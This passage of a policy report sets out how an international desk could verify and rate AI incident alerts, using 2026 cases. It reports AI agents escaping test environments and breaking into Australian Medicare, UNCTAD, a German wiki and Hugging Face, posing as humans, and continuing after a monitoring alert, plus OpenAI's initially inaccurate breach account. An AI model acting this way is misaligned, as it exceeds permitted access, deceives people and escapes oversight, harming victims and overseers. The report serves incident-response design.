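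The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reported in 2021 under Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, thought the declaration should have come at the committee's first meeting. It also thought the WHO could have told countries to assume, as a precaution, that the disease was spreading between people. It recommended letting the WHO publish information about outbreaks without a government's approval and send investigators at short notice. The recent amendments don't give the WHO a right to send investigators without the state's consent.

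WHO staff already had enough evidence to justify the precaution. They knew that a respiratory disease of unknown cause had put dozens of people in hospital, and that a related coronavirus had spread between people in 2003. An AI desk will often face the same combination of a plausible danger and a reassuring statement from whoever holds the data. Deciding in advance how much weight to give such a statement would help.

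### Ebola again in 2026

Some signals arrive too late for this sorting to matter. An alert about an unexplained illness in Ituri, in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, was issued on 5 May 2026. The first Ebola tests came back negative because they covered only the Zaire species of the virus. Ten days after the alert, a laboratory in Kinshasa used broader tests and identified a rarer species, Bundibugyo.

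By then it may have been spreading for about two months. In an August analysis, the WHO cites a study of 139 virus genomes that dates their common ancestor to early or mid-March. The analysis compares this outbreak with the two earlier ones of the same species. Laboratories have become faster, but recognising outbreaks is still slow. In 2007, when the virus was new to science, about 119 days passed between the first alert and confirmation. In 2012 confirmation took 14 days, but the virus had already been spreading for at least 35 days before anyone raised the alert.

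The delay did more damage in 2026 because Ituri is a busy mining area with an armed conflict, where people move around a lot and response teams struggle to reach them. By mid-November there were 11,228 confirmed cases and 5,475 confirmed deaths, according to the WHO's *Alert and response* page.

EIOS can find a report in almost any language, but only after someone notices the deaths and mentions them. In its analysis, the WHO recommends treating clusters of unexplained deaths, and illness among health workers, as early signals in themselves.

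The negative tests were accurate but too narrow to settle the question that mattered. An AI desk could make the same mistake if it found that no publicly released model was behind an attack and closed the case, even though the attack came from a model still in testing.

### Fewer people to make the calls

The WHO has been doing this work with a shrinking staff and budget. After the United States, its largest contributor, announced its withdrawal, the WHO cut its base budget for 2026–2027 by 21%, from a planned $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. By 13 March 2026 it had recorded 2,507 staff departures (Sassmannshausen, 2026, *WHO Member States Warn of Acute Operational Risks Amidst Severe Budget Cuts*). Its fund for the first days of an emergency held less than $20 million in May, against a target of $100 million.

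The emergencies workforce also shrank, losing 23% of its staff according to the independent committee that oversees the Health Emergencies Programme. The WHO Regional Office for Africa went from 2,540 staff in January 2025 to 1,948 in July 2026, though about three quarters of those who remain work in country offices, where much of the verification happens.

It is unclear how much the cuts have harmed triage. Weekly scanning has continued, and in mid-August 2026 the WHO went through about 628,000 items, escalated 14 and verified two events. There were 396 substantiated events in 2025, fewer than the 494 verified threats in 2024, but the two figures may not measure the same thing, and a year with fewer threats would also lower the total. In its analysis of the late response in Ituri, the WHO does not mention the cuts as a cause.

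I suspect any damage will show up first in verification. Software can scan as many articles with a quarter fewer staff, but verification needs people to visit health ministries and persuade district doctors to send samples. If a country office replied slowly, the weekly figures would look much like those for a quiet week.

The oversight committee is also worried about the authority of the head of the emergencies programme. Member states originally wanted the post to rank as Deputy Director-General and be filled by competition, so that the rest of the organisation couldn't sideline emergency work. The post has since dropped a rank, the Director-General now fills it directly, and its holder has lost a permanent seat in the group where the Director-General meets the heads of the regions. Ramakrishnan quotes the committee as calling this "a substantial erosion of the position's institutional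 authority". In 2014, the staff who recognised the danger of Ebola had trouble getting through to that level of the organisation.

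## Receiving an AI alert and judging whether it is credible

The WHO finds many outbreaks by searching the news. An AI desk could do some of this, but the first signs of an AI incident are usually in server records, which outsiders don't see until an insider shares them. The desk would depend more on people getting in touch, so it would have to be easy to reach, even for strangers, and still be able to detect false reports.

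### Who might send an alert

States and developers are the easiest senders to authenticate. The duty officer can call them back on a number the secretariat already holds, if each has named a contact point that answers at night and somebody has tested the number. Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, note that the defence telephone link between the United States and China needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call. Calls on the hotline between Washington and Beijing went unanswered after the bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after a mid-air collision in 2001. Karson and Koh recommend regular non-emergency exchanges to keep a new channel working, with people who understand AI within reach at both ends.

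A hospital or a small company won't be on any contact list. The officer can look up its switchboard number and ask for the person who signed the message, or go through the country's contact point, which is slower but brings in people who know the place.

Outside researchers may be the most productive source of alerts. Insurance Business' *Whoops, we did it again* observes that they tend to notice misbehaving AI systems before the laboratories do. Their identity matters less to an alert's credibility than a government's does, because they can often attach evidence that others can check.

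Whistleblowers inside a developer may know the most but be least able to identify themselves. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists whistleblower protection among the gaps in the UK's rules. The desk could offer a channel that lets it reply to sources without learning who they are, and ask them for something only an insider would have, such as a model's internal name or a few lines of a log. If the officer then calls the developer, the question has to be broad enough not to reveal the source.

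AI agents might send alerts too. Two hotlines now let them report suspected misbehaviour by other agents, according to Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026). An agent working on the same task as the suspect may have seen more than any human and could attach a full record. But its operator can tell it to lie, text planted on a web page can mislead it, and one person running many copies could send thousands of reports. The secretariat should probably authenticate the person or company responsible for the agent and treat its report as a tip.

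AI agents may not identify themselves as AI. The Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 reports in *独立报告：OpenAI智能体攻击联合国网站* (2026) that security researchers found OpenAI's agents had created fake email addresses and claimed not to be robots. An officer who gets an email alert from a stranger should therefore ask to speak with the sender, though even a voice may no longer be strong evidence that the sender is human.

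### What a first message should contain

A first message only has to let the officer reply and start checking, so it can be short. It should cover:

- who is reporting, and how to reach them right now
- what happened, where and when, with the time zone
- what the sender saw and what they are inferring
- which AI system and developer they suspect, and why
- whether the event is still going on, and who could stop it
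- which logs or other records exist, and who holds them
- who else knows

"Unknown" should be an acceptable answer to any of these except the contact details. A longer form can follow the next day. Karson and Koh suggest basing a standard template on existing work, such as the common reporting framework for AI incidents from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

The secretariat should insist on a time zone for any reported time, because an engineer searching the wrong day's logs would find nothing. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, dates the breach of Australia's Medicare statistics service to 18 June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which works from official documents, puts it at around four or five in the morning on 19 June. Both are right, because it was still 18 June in California.

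### What the law makes developers report

According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), no US federal law clearly requires a developer to report that an AI system has broken out of its test environment. Some states have their own rules. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours from discovery if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Critical safety incidents include a loss of control that injures someone and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which must also accept them from the public.

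New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the beginning of 2027. They use essentially the same definition but cut the ordinary deadline to 72 hours.

In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Fortune (2026) reports deadlines of 15 days, or two days for the most severe incidents. Those figures seem to come from the code of practice that accompanies the Act, since Article 55 doesn't specify a number of days.

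Other governments are still deciding whether to require reporting. Australia has accepted a recommendation to consider compulsory reporting with a deadline, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this creates no duty and sets no start date. The British committee counts the lack of mandatory incident reporting as another gap in the UK's rules.

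Fischer and Presta think no breakout so far has clearly met the American definition. Even where these laws apply, the reports go to authorities in the place that passed the law, so an international secretariat wouldn't automatically receive them. None of the laws appears to oblige a developer to tell a victim abroad. The secretariat could ask the receiving authorities to forward the reports, though confidentiality rules might prevent some of them from doing so quickly.

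### Late notices in 2026

The best-documented notice so far is the one OpenAI sent to Australia about Medicare. In November the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which Information Age used to reconstruct the timeline.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, 55 days after it happened, during a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs. The company waited another 29 days before emailing Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at 2.42 am on 10 September, Australian time. The email went to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day, so they didn't see the message until almost 36 hours later, although the agency has a security centre that works around the clock. They began validating the report after the weekend and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September.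 The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived. Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September, according to Guardian reporting summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

The public inbox accounted for only a day and a half of the delay, though it attracted much of the criticism. OpenAI took nearly two months to notice the breach and another month to report it. A 72-hour reporting rule, if it had covered this case, would have brought the email forward to about 15 August. It would not have shortened the first 55 days, because such laws count the time from when the developer discovers the incident.

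The wording of the message probably mattered as well. OpenAI wrote about a "security vulnerability", and the agency's staff began checking for one, as they would after any tip from the public. The email also explained that an AI model had already used the vulnerability. But the *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department, found that the government's procedures suited malicious hacking and weren't designed to recognise something this new. Officials were unsure how novel the incident was, which kept them from considering its wider implications early. The alert might have reached senior people sooner if OpenAI had opened by saying that an AI system had entered a government computer without permission.

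In the email, OpenAI also wrote that it had found no evidence of the model accessing credentials, such as passwords and keys. On 28 September it published an apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes OpenAI's revised account, in which the model had retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics.

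OpenAI has said it held back because it wanted to give agencies a detailed account after completing its investigation. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had learnt "it is better to inform, even with partial information", Pearlman reports. In May, by contrast, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which OpenAI belongs, had advised against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. The advice appears in its slides for a government workshop, published as NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026).

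A law can provide for both speed and thoroughness by requiring a few lines immediately and the analysis later, much as the IAEA passes on a notification before assessing it. The Australian case supports this approach, since OpenAI waited four weeks to be thorough and its first message still needed correcting.

The same review found activity at three other Australian public bodies. OpenAI notified the Victorian health department on 10 September, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau on 18 September and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*. An international desk that received the first notice could have asked immediately who else was affected.

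Less is public about Google's case. Fischer and Presta write that Google's Gemini model hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it, and that Google told the public nearly two months later, when the Wall Street Journal asked for a comment. The three companies may have known earlier, but other governments might still not know if the Journal hadn't asked.

On 26 September, Rowan H-J (2026) reported in *OpenAI agents tried to bruteforce a UN website's API fields* that OpenAI agents had scanned the statistics site of UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, about 16,500 times between 13 April and 19 June. The next day, 澎湃新闻 quoted OpenAI as saying that it was reviewing the findings and had contacted the UN. UNCTAD then confirmed that OpenAI had notified it of more than 16,000 attempts, and said it had lost no confidential data and the service had kept running (Arete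 News, *OpenAI ‘rogue AI’ incident tests safeguards debated at U.N*, 2026). The date of OpenAI's notice isn't public, so it is unclear whether the company or the researcher raised the matter first.

OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German wiki, and the company discussed the incident publicly only after a Reuters story. According to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, OpenAI said the industry still lacked a clear standard for reporting misalignment, its term for AI behaviour that nobody intended. Fortune wrote that the European Commission confirmed receiving a report on the wiki but wouldn't say when.

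### Seven questions about credibility

Once the officer has a message and a way to reply, they can start the checks below, which are ordered roughly from least to most effort. The times are rough estimates unless a real case is mentioned.

1. Does the message come from the sender it names? The contact point can confirm this, and a generalist can get the answer by telephone in minutes. For a sender who isn't on the list it may take an hour or two. An anonymous sender can't pass this check, and the officer should carry on with the others.

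2. How does the sender know? Only the sender can explain this, usually in one call, and a generalist can ask. An engineer who watched the agent's commands appear in a log is a better source than a ministry repeating what a hospital told it. The officer should find out who saw the event first and call that person.

3. Has anything happened at the place named? The victim holds the evidence. A generalist can confirm a hospital outage in minutes, but a quiet intrusion takes the victim's own security staff much longer. Services Australia needed four days, including a weekend, to confirm the vulnerability after it had read OpenAI's description, and it had help from penetration testers, who break into systems to find their flaws.

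4. Could an AI system have done this? Published test results contain part of the answer, and national institutes and developers have the rest. An in-house AI expert can give a first view within an hour, including on whether a human hacker could have done it just as easily. The expert has to allow for unreleased models, such as the experimental one that broke into the Medicare service.

5. Do the technical details fit together? The sender supplies logs, transcripts and network addresses, and an in-house expert with some security experience can go through them in a few hours. Do the times agree across different records? Do the addresses belong to a company that could have hosted the agent? Anyone can get an AI to write a convincing transcript, so one detail that the desk can confirm elsewhere is worth more than ten pages it can't.

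6. Does anyone else have evidence of their own? Other victims, cloud companies, researchers and national cybersecurity agencies might. A generalist can ask them, and answers may take hours or days. It takes more expertise to judge what they send. Rowan H-J, for instance, linked the UNCTAD scans to OpenAI without seeing the company's logs. Of 54 internet addresses behind related wiki pages and searches, 45 had also made edits in the wiki episode that OpenAI had acknowledged, and the agents had labelled some of their pages with names such as "CHATGPTTEST1".

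7. Do the developer's records show its system doing this? Only the developer can answer. With an exact time and a network address to search for, it might take hours. OpenAI's search through its old runs, without any such lead, took weeks.

An in-house expert can't replace the developer's answer but can judge how reliable it is. The weight of "We have found no evidence" depends on whether the company has searched all the relevant runs or hasn't looked. According to Insurance Business, Anthropic discovered its own incidents only after OpenAI had gone public and Anthropic staff had checked over 140,000 test runs by hand. An honest denial from Anthropic before that audit would have been wrong. A developer may also decline to answer. According to Fortune, Congressman Pat Ryan says OpenAI refused to respond when he and a colleague asked, after the Hugging Face hack, whether it knew of similar cases.

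The officer should start by sending the developer its question, because the answer may take longest, and work through the other questions while waiting. An alert from a whistleblower is an exception, because even asking the developer could expose the source.

For the hospital alert that arrived at 2 a.m. on Sunday, a generalist could confirm before 3 a.m. who sent it and whether the outage was real. An expert woken by phone could say by 4 a.m. whether the story was plausible and whether the agency's logs supported it. The desk would then probably know enough to choose between monitoring the situation and escalating it, though it still wouldn't know whether the named model was responsible.

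### Hoaxes, political alerts and honest mistakes

A hoaxer has to invent details, so the best defence is to ask for ones that someone else can check, such as the name of the hospital's night manager. Most hoaxes should fail within the first hour, but a careful one might not. For example, someone who had broken into a hospital's computer systems could blame an AI model to mislead investigators. The outage and the logs would then be genuine, and only the attribution would be false.

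Political alerts are harder to judge because the sender is who they claim to be. A government might report a rival country's laboratory on weak evidence, or select accurate facts that give a misleading impression. Developers also have an interest in their competitors' failures. Karson and Koh would limit their proposed channel to factual, technical information and exclude attribution. A secretariat could adopt part of this rule by recording "an agent entered these machines at this time" separately from "the agent came from this company", and judging the credibility of each. It could often warn other hospitals based on the first statement alone.

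When the sender of an alert stands to gain from it, the secretariat should look harder for a second source, but should not discount the alert for that reason alone. Victims have an interest in being believed, and so do researchers who want attention for their work.

Honest mistakes are probably the most common problem. A tired administrator may take a human intruder for an AI agent, or a faulty update for an intrusion. OpenAI's statement about credentials was presumably an honest mistake too, and it made the incident look milder than it was. The officer should record when each statement was made and what evidence it was based on, and ask again a day later. The officer should also thank senders who correct an earlier message, since people who expect blame for a wrong first report will wait to report until they are certain.

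### How much a second source adds

Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of alerts are genuine, and that 90% of genuine alerts and 10% of false ones pass the desk's check. Out of 1,000 alerts, 20 are genuine and 980 are false. Of these, 18 genuine alerts and 98 false ones pass, so about 16% of the 116 alerts that pass are genuine.

Although the check is right nine times out of ten, that figure is low because real emergencies are rare, as in the earlier example.

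Suppose a second check, just as accurate, uses separate evidence. On average, about 16.2 of the 18 genuine alerts and 9.8 of the 98 false ones also pass this check. The probability that an alert passing both checks is genuine rises to 16.2 out of 26, or about 62%.

The same calculation is quicker with odds. A genuine alert is nine times as likely to pass as a false one, so each independent pass multiplies the odds that the alert is genuine by nine. Those odds start at 1 to 49 and rise to 9 to 49 after one pass and 81 to 49 after two. A third independent pass would bring the probability to about 94%.

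A second source that only repeats the first adds no evidence. A newspaper that has spoken only to the same engineer will repeat the engineer's claim whether or not the alert is true, so the probability stays at 16%. Real sources are often partly independent, for example when two hospitals have separate logs but the same security contractor has interpreted both.

A 16% probability can still be enough to escalate. Under the rule from the beginning of the report, escalating then does less expected harm if missing a real emergency would be more than about five and a half times as bad as a false alarm. That is easily true for an alert about hospitals, but may not be for one about a defaced statistics page. The check also rejects two of the 20 genuine alerts, so the desk shouldn't delete rejected alerts.

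The UNCTAD case shows how hard it can be to count independent sources. Within three days, a researcher, a Chinese news outlet and UNCTAD had all described more than 16,000 attempts on the site. The news outlet was reporting the researcher's work, so it added no evidence about the attempts. UNCTAD was passing on what OpenAI had told it. The desk would have two independent sources if OpenAI took the figure from its own logs, but only one if OpenAI took it from the researcher's post, which the company was reviewing at the time. The officer could ask OpenAI where the figure came from.

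## Rating how severe an AI event is

By 4 a.m. on the Sunday of the hospital alert, staff at the desk may believe that something is attacking hospitals but not know whether it will hit more than four. The officer still has to give the severity a number, because a credible report of a minor event can wait until Monday, and this event may be too serious to wait.

### What a first rating has to cover

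The harm already done is the easiest part to rate, because staff at the four hospitals can tell the officer which operations they have cancelled and whether any patients have suffered. The harm still possible depends on what the agent can reach next, such as the records that hold drug doses. The officer also has to ask whether the agent has reached systems in another country, whether the hospitals can undo the damage, and whether anyone can still stop the agent. Without that last question, an agent that its developer had switched off would get the same rating as one that was still copying itself.

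Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, divide reversibility into four layers: whether someone can halt the harmful process, whether the responsible organisation can regain control of the system, whether engineers can restore the machines, data and model weights to their earlier state, and whether society can recover, including its trust in the affected institutions. They expect the question of halting to take hours to answer, control days to weeks, technical repair weeks to months, and societal recovery possibly years.

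For each layer, they define *D* as the share of the change that nobody can reverse, from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (permanent). Hardly anyone will know *D* on the first day, so the desk uses the highest value consistent with the first report and lowers it as evidence arrives. If nobody can regain control of the system, *D* counts as 1 for both technical repair and society.

The reasoning comes from environmental economics, where Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that keeping options open until better information arrives has value when damage may be permanent and its consequences are uncertain. Triage staff can lower a rating the next day if it was too high, but they may lose their only chance to contain the agent if it was too low.

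Rating an event by its worst case favors vague reports, because they leave more severe outcomes open. An anonymous two-line message about a runaway agent could outrank a documented hospital outage. The desk should therefore record the worst case and the report's credibility separately, and combine them only when it decides whether to escalate.

### Why the nuclear scale comes too late

The obvious model for an AI severity scale is the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which dates from 1990. It has seven levels, each about ten times as severe as the one below. Countries use it voluntarily to rate their own events. They consider an event's effects on people and the environment, the state of the barriers that contain radioactive material, and any failure of the safety layers that should have prevented the event.

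But INES is a tool for informing the public, and the IAEA's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* page warns against using it to trigger emergency action. The IAEA's *The Use of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* (2014) explains that this is because raters look back at what happened, while responders have to protect people in advance.

The guidance uses Fukushima as an example. From the first day it was clear that the reactors had lost their cooling, which meant Level 3 for the safety layers. Nobody knew whether the fuel had melted, so the rating for the barriers could have been anything from 0 to 5. The amount of radioactive material that had escaped was also unknown, so the rating for people and the environment could have been anything from 0 to 7. The overall rating was therefore between 3 and 7, a ten-thousandfold range in severity on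 this type of scale.

Japan rated the Fukushima accident Level 4 within days, then raised the rating to Level 5 a week after the earthquake and to Level 7 about a month after the earthquake. The authorities had evacuated everyone within 20 kilometres long before the Level 7 rating. The IAEA recommends issuing a final rating only when nobody expects it to change, probably after the emergency has ended.

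Nuclear officials don't need a severity rating to decide when to act, because other rules cover that. The Early Notification Convention applies when radiation could cross a border. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission doesn't require plant operators to use the INES severity scale when they notify outsiders, according to its *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale* page.

An AI desk could still borrow the idea of a provisional rating. The IAEA suggests wording such as "at least Level 3" when the upper end is unknown, which would suit the hospital alert. It also cautions that frequent changes can make it look as though nobody understands the situation, so a desk might revise its internal rating every hour but update the public much less often.

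### The eight gates

Gomez and colleagues, of the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce and The Future Society, wanted a test that works before the facts are known. They began with 27 possible criteria and arranged eight of them as gates in a flowchart. Using the flowchart, the assessor escalates an event for an international response, discards it, or issues what the framework calls an "alert". This is an outgoing message that offers other countries information or help, so "notice" is a clearer name for it.

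At gate 1, the assessor asks whether AI was a cause and records high, medium or low confidence in the answer. Doubtful cases stay in the process while staff look for more evidence. At gate 2, the assessor checks whether the event falls in an excluded domain. Some laws exclude military systems, for example, but this framework is meant to exclude nothing.

Gate 3 holds the triggers for immediate escalation, which don't require any harm to have occurred. They resemble the WHO's short list of diseases that a country must report from the first case. There are three:

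- an AI system has given expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- someone has taken the weights of a model that would be significantly useful for misuse, and nobody has confirmed containment
- the developer lacks a confirmed ability to intervene in, correct or shut down the system

At gate 4 the assessor checks whether the incident is part of a pattern. Incidents may share a technical cause (such as the same model), a way of using AI, or a behaviour that appears in different models. The assessor rates related incidents together as one event if they happened within about 30 days of each other for a technical cause, 60 days for a way of using AI, or 90 days for a behaviour. A developer can spot technical links among its own incidents, but comparing incidents between companies requires a central body that sees everyone's reports, and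 a secretariat could be best placed to do this.

The assessor rates the event's severity at Gate 5, first checking whether the harm fits any of ten categories, including physical injury, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms. The assessor then rates each category from 1 to 5 (negligible, minor, substantial, severe or catastrophic). A 4 or 5 in any category triggers escalation.

The assessor can still escalate a lower-scoring event at gate 6 because of its spread. Confirmed harm in two countries is enough. If the harm has reached only one country but is spreading across borders, the assessor escalates if another country has to act to contain it or the harm is irreversible, and otherwise issues a notice. The assessor also considers whether the affected country can cope, which is hard to judge at night unless someone has studied that country beforehand. WHO members report every year on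 15 of their own health-emergency capacities, but governments have nothing similar for AI.

At Gate 7, the assessor also escalates events that are contained but have done permanent damage with consequences abroad. At Gate 8, the assessor sends a notice about any event that narrowly avoided reaching Level 4, if the same failure could plausibly affect other developers or countries. The assessor discards any remaining events.

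### Ten incidents on paper

Gomez and colleagues then applied the gates to ten documented incidents and variations on each. They chose cases to cover the main types of risk and to stress-test the rules, so the share that escalated can't be used to estimate how often real alerts would.

Five events escalated. In one, hackers linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against infrastructure in several countries. In another, thousands of people had used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. The other three were psychological harm among chatbot users and two overlapping Russian influence campaigns, one of which planted propaganda online so that AI companies would train on it.

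Two cases led to notices. In one, security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. In the other, an agent using the name "MJ Rathbun" published a written attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code.

The team discarded three cases: an alleged poison plot in India with no confirmed AI involvement, Israel's reported use of AI to choose targets in Gaza, and OpenAI's alleged failure to warn Canadian police about a ChatGPT user who later carried out a school shooting.

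The framework worked best on events with a clear beginning and a traceable cause, such as the hacking campaign. It did much worse on harm that builds up. Grok users were producing about 6,700 images an hour at the peak, but a single image might rate only 2 or 3. Gomez and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how the images rated together. In one passage they credit the severity gate with catching the incident. In another they write that the incident never reached Level 4 and escalated because it had crossed borders, with investigations in twelve jurisdictions. Elsewhere they put the combined severity at 4 or 5. A duty officer on a night shift is unlikely to settle a question that the designers of the gates have not.

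Psychological harm didn't fit the scale, because the thresholds for Level 4 describe tangible outcomes and none of them covers distress or emotional dependence. An event rated Level 3 in several categories still doesn't reach Level 4. The scale also makes no allowance for children, although the research group AI Forensics found that nearly a tenth of the Grok material it recovered showed minors.

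Another difficulty is that this harm is continuous. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Since ChatGPT is available almost everywhere, these cases would meet the test for cross-border spread every week. Gomez and colleagues suggest escalating only when the rate rises abnormally, much as banks tolerate some fraud and investigate when losses exceed the usual level. This seems right, but there is no agreed normal rate, and the companies hold the data.

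The severity scale handles near misses poorly because it measures only harm that has already happened. Moltbook scored 2 or 3 at gate 5, even though the exposed accounts could have led to harm rated 4 or 5, and gate 8 kept it from being discarded. The Indian case is more worrying. The team discarded it at gate 1 because nobody had shown that the suspect used AI, but under their own rules an uncertain case should stay in while staff investigate. They ask whether the framework needs a "hold for investigation" status. The team also discarded the Gaza case at gate 2 because it was military, although the framework is supposed to cover every domain and the case would have been the most severe of the ten.

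These faults can be fixed, and publishing them was useful. The bigger limitation is that the team tested its own rules with hindsight and no time pressure. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might reach different answers, and recommend exercises with officials and developers. Until someone runs those exercises, the test is evidence that the gates cover the right subjects, but it provides little evidence about whether two officers would give the same event the same rating.

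### Should the laws wait for harm?

The main criticism in Gomez and Machado's *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* is that the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 mostly require harm to have happened before a developer must report. Under SB 53, for example, stolen model weights count as a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to death or injury. A developer can see someone copying the weights but not what the thief does with them. Gomez and Machado warn that by the time anyone confirms the harm, it may be too late to intervene.

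There are exceptions. SB 53 covers some cases of a model deceiving its developer even if nobody gets hurt. The EU Act's definition includes breaches of fundamental-rights law, though an engineer can't easily identify one from a log. The Act's code of practice also sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of model weights. But lawyers doubt that any of the 2026 breakouts clearly met the American definition, so the criticism already applies to real events.

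Gomez and colleagues would act before harm occurs only if the time to intervene is short, severe and possibly irreversible harm is likely, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its results. Acting early leads to more false alarms, which they say could cause needless disruption and weaken confidence in the process. They don't estimate how many false alarms there would be.

Even if only one in 20 of the extra escalations concerned a real disaster, the earlier rule about expected harm would favour escalating if missing the disaster were more than 19 times as bad as a false alarm. That is surely the case for stolen weights that could help someone make a biological weapon.

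The trigger for loss of control is much harder to defend as written. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so on a literal reading its developer can never shut it down, and every incident involving one would escalate. The opposite problem arose in the "MJ Rathbun" case, where the team decided that the developer could still intervene although nobody had identified the model or its developer. A better question might be whether the agent is still active and whether anyone, including its operator or hosting company, has shown that they can stop it.

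Separate thresholds for reporting and escalation would also remove much of the worry about false alarms. If a law made developers report stolen weights immediately, each false alarm would take up a few hours of a duty officer's time, whereas automatic escalation would wake ministers. The case for changing what developers must report is therefore stronger than the case for escalating every such report.

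### Two events, rated twice

The breach of Australia's Medicare statistics service and the Moltbook exposure show how much a rating can depend on what others disclose. The first day for Medicare is 10 September 2026, when OpenAI's email arrived. For Moltbook it is the day in January when researchers at the security company Wiz found the database. Gomez and colleagues rated Moltbook, but their paper predates the Medicare breach, so the Medicare ratings below come from applying their rules.

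| Gate | Medicare, 10 September | Medicare, 10 October | Moltbook, first day and a month later | Could a secretariat answer alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI a cause? | Yes, by OpenAI's account | Yes | Perhaps; close to an ordinary security flaw | Yes, given these first reports |
| 2. In scope? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Immediate trigger? | No, if OpenAI still controlled the model | Same | No | No |
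| 4. Part of a pattern? | Possibly | Yes | None known | Partly, with an AI expert |
| 5. Level 4 or 5? | No, on the facts given | No | No, 2 or 3 | Only provisionally |
| 6. Spread across borders? | No, if rated alone | Yes: **escalate** | No | Yes, once the victims are known |
| 7. Permanent harm felt abroad? | No sign of it | Not reached | No sign of it | No |
| 8. Near miss? | Probably: **notice** | Not reached | Yes: **notice** | Yes, with an AI expert |

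OpenAI's first email, with its assurance about credentials, described what looked like minor harm in one country. An expert would probably still have sent a notice at gate 8, because a model that gets into one health service could get into another that holds patient records. A generalist reading about a "security vulnerability" might well have discarded the email.

A month later the desk would also have known about the stolen credentials, the three other Australian bodies and the German wiki. No single incident was severe, but together they had caused confirmed harm in at least two countries, which is enough to escalate.

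The harm hadn't grown in that month, because the model had entered the Medicare service in June, but people had learned of more related incidents. A desk that already knew about the July break-in at Hugging Face, and treated it as the same behaviour, could have escalated on the first day. An outside expert could have made that link, though only OpenAI could have confirmed a shared technical cause.

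The time limits at gate 4 could have caused a problem. OpenAI's email arrived 84 days after the breach, so a desk counting back from the email would have found the 30-day and 60-day windows already closed. Gomez and colleagues admit they have no way to reopen a window when evidence arrives late. EU rules for banks combine incidents with the same cause over six months, which looks more realistic.

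Moltbook gets the same rating on both dates, but a steady rating may mean only that an important fact is still missing. The Wiz researchers got in within three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million tokens that let software act as a user's agent. Some of those agents had permission to handle money. Moltbook secured the database within hours. When Gomez and colleagues published in April, it was still unknown whether someone malicious had got in earlier, because only Moltbook had the access logs. If thieves had used the tokens to move money, the event would have been rated 4 or 5 and escalated.

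### Rules, expertise and access

A trained generalist with a checklist can decide whether an event is in scope, count the countries with confirmed harm, apply the time windows and record the worst case consistent with the evidence. These tasks only require following rules, but the rules need to be more precise than those in the current draft.

It takes an AI expert to judge whether two agents showed the same behaviour, or whether a near miss at one company could happen at another. Other judgements need different specialists. An AI engineer is no better placed than the duty officer to judge how badly a chatbot has harmed a vulnerable user, or what a hospital can safely do without its scheduling system. Software isn't yet a reliable substitute, since in one comparison that Gomez and colleagues cite, a language model and human raters disagreed on severity 20% of the time.

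Establishing three of the most important facts requires access: whether anyone can stop the system, how far it has spread and what it took. The developer usually has this information, though at Moltbook the platform had it, and for the Russian campaigns intelligence analysts and journalists supplied the links. The secretariat will have to ask for it, however many experts it hires. The worst-case rule at least gives a developer with good news a reason to answer quickly, because the provisional rating stays high until the developer responds.

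## What outside experts could establish about the 2026 OpenAI incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face without being told to. Over the next two months, Hugging Face, OpenAI, a small team of outside investigators and a UN panel each published an account, each with a different level of access. Together, these accounts are the best available evidence of how much a few experts can learn about an AI emergency, and how fast.

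### Who knew what, and when

OpenAI had warnings long before the break-in. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken over an internal server. The responders took the server offline, and the tests resumed two days later. The leaders responsible for incident response hadn't yet understood the significance of the agents' messages.

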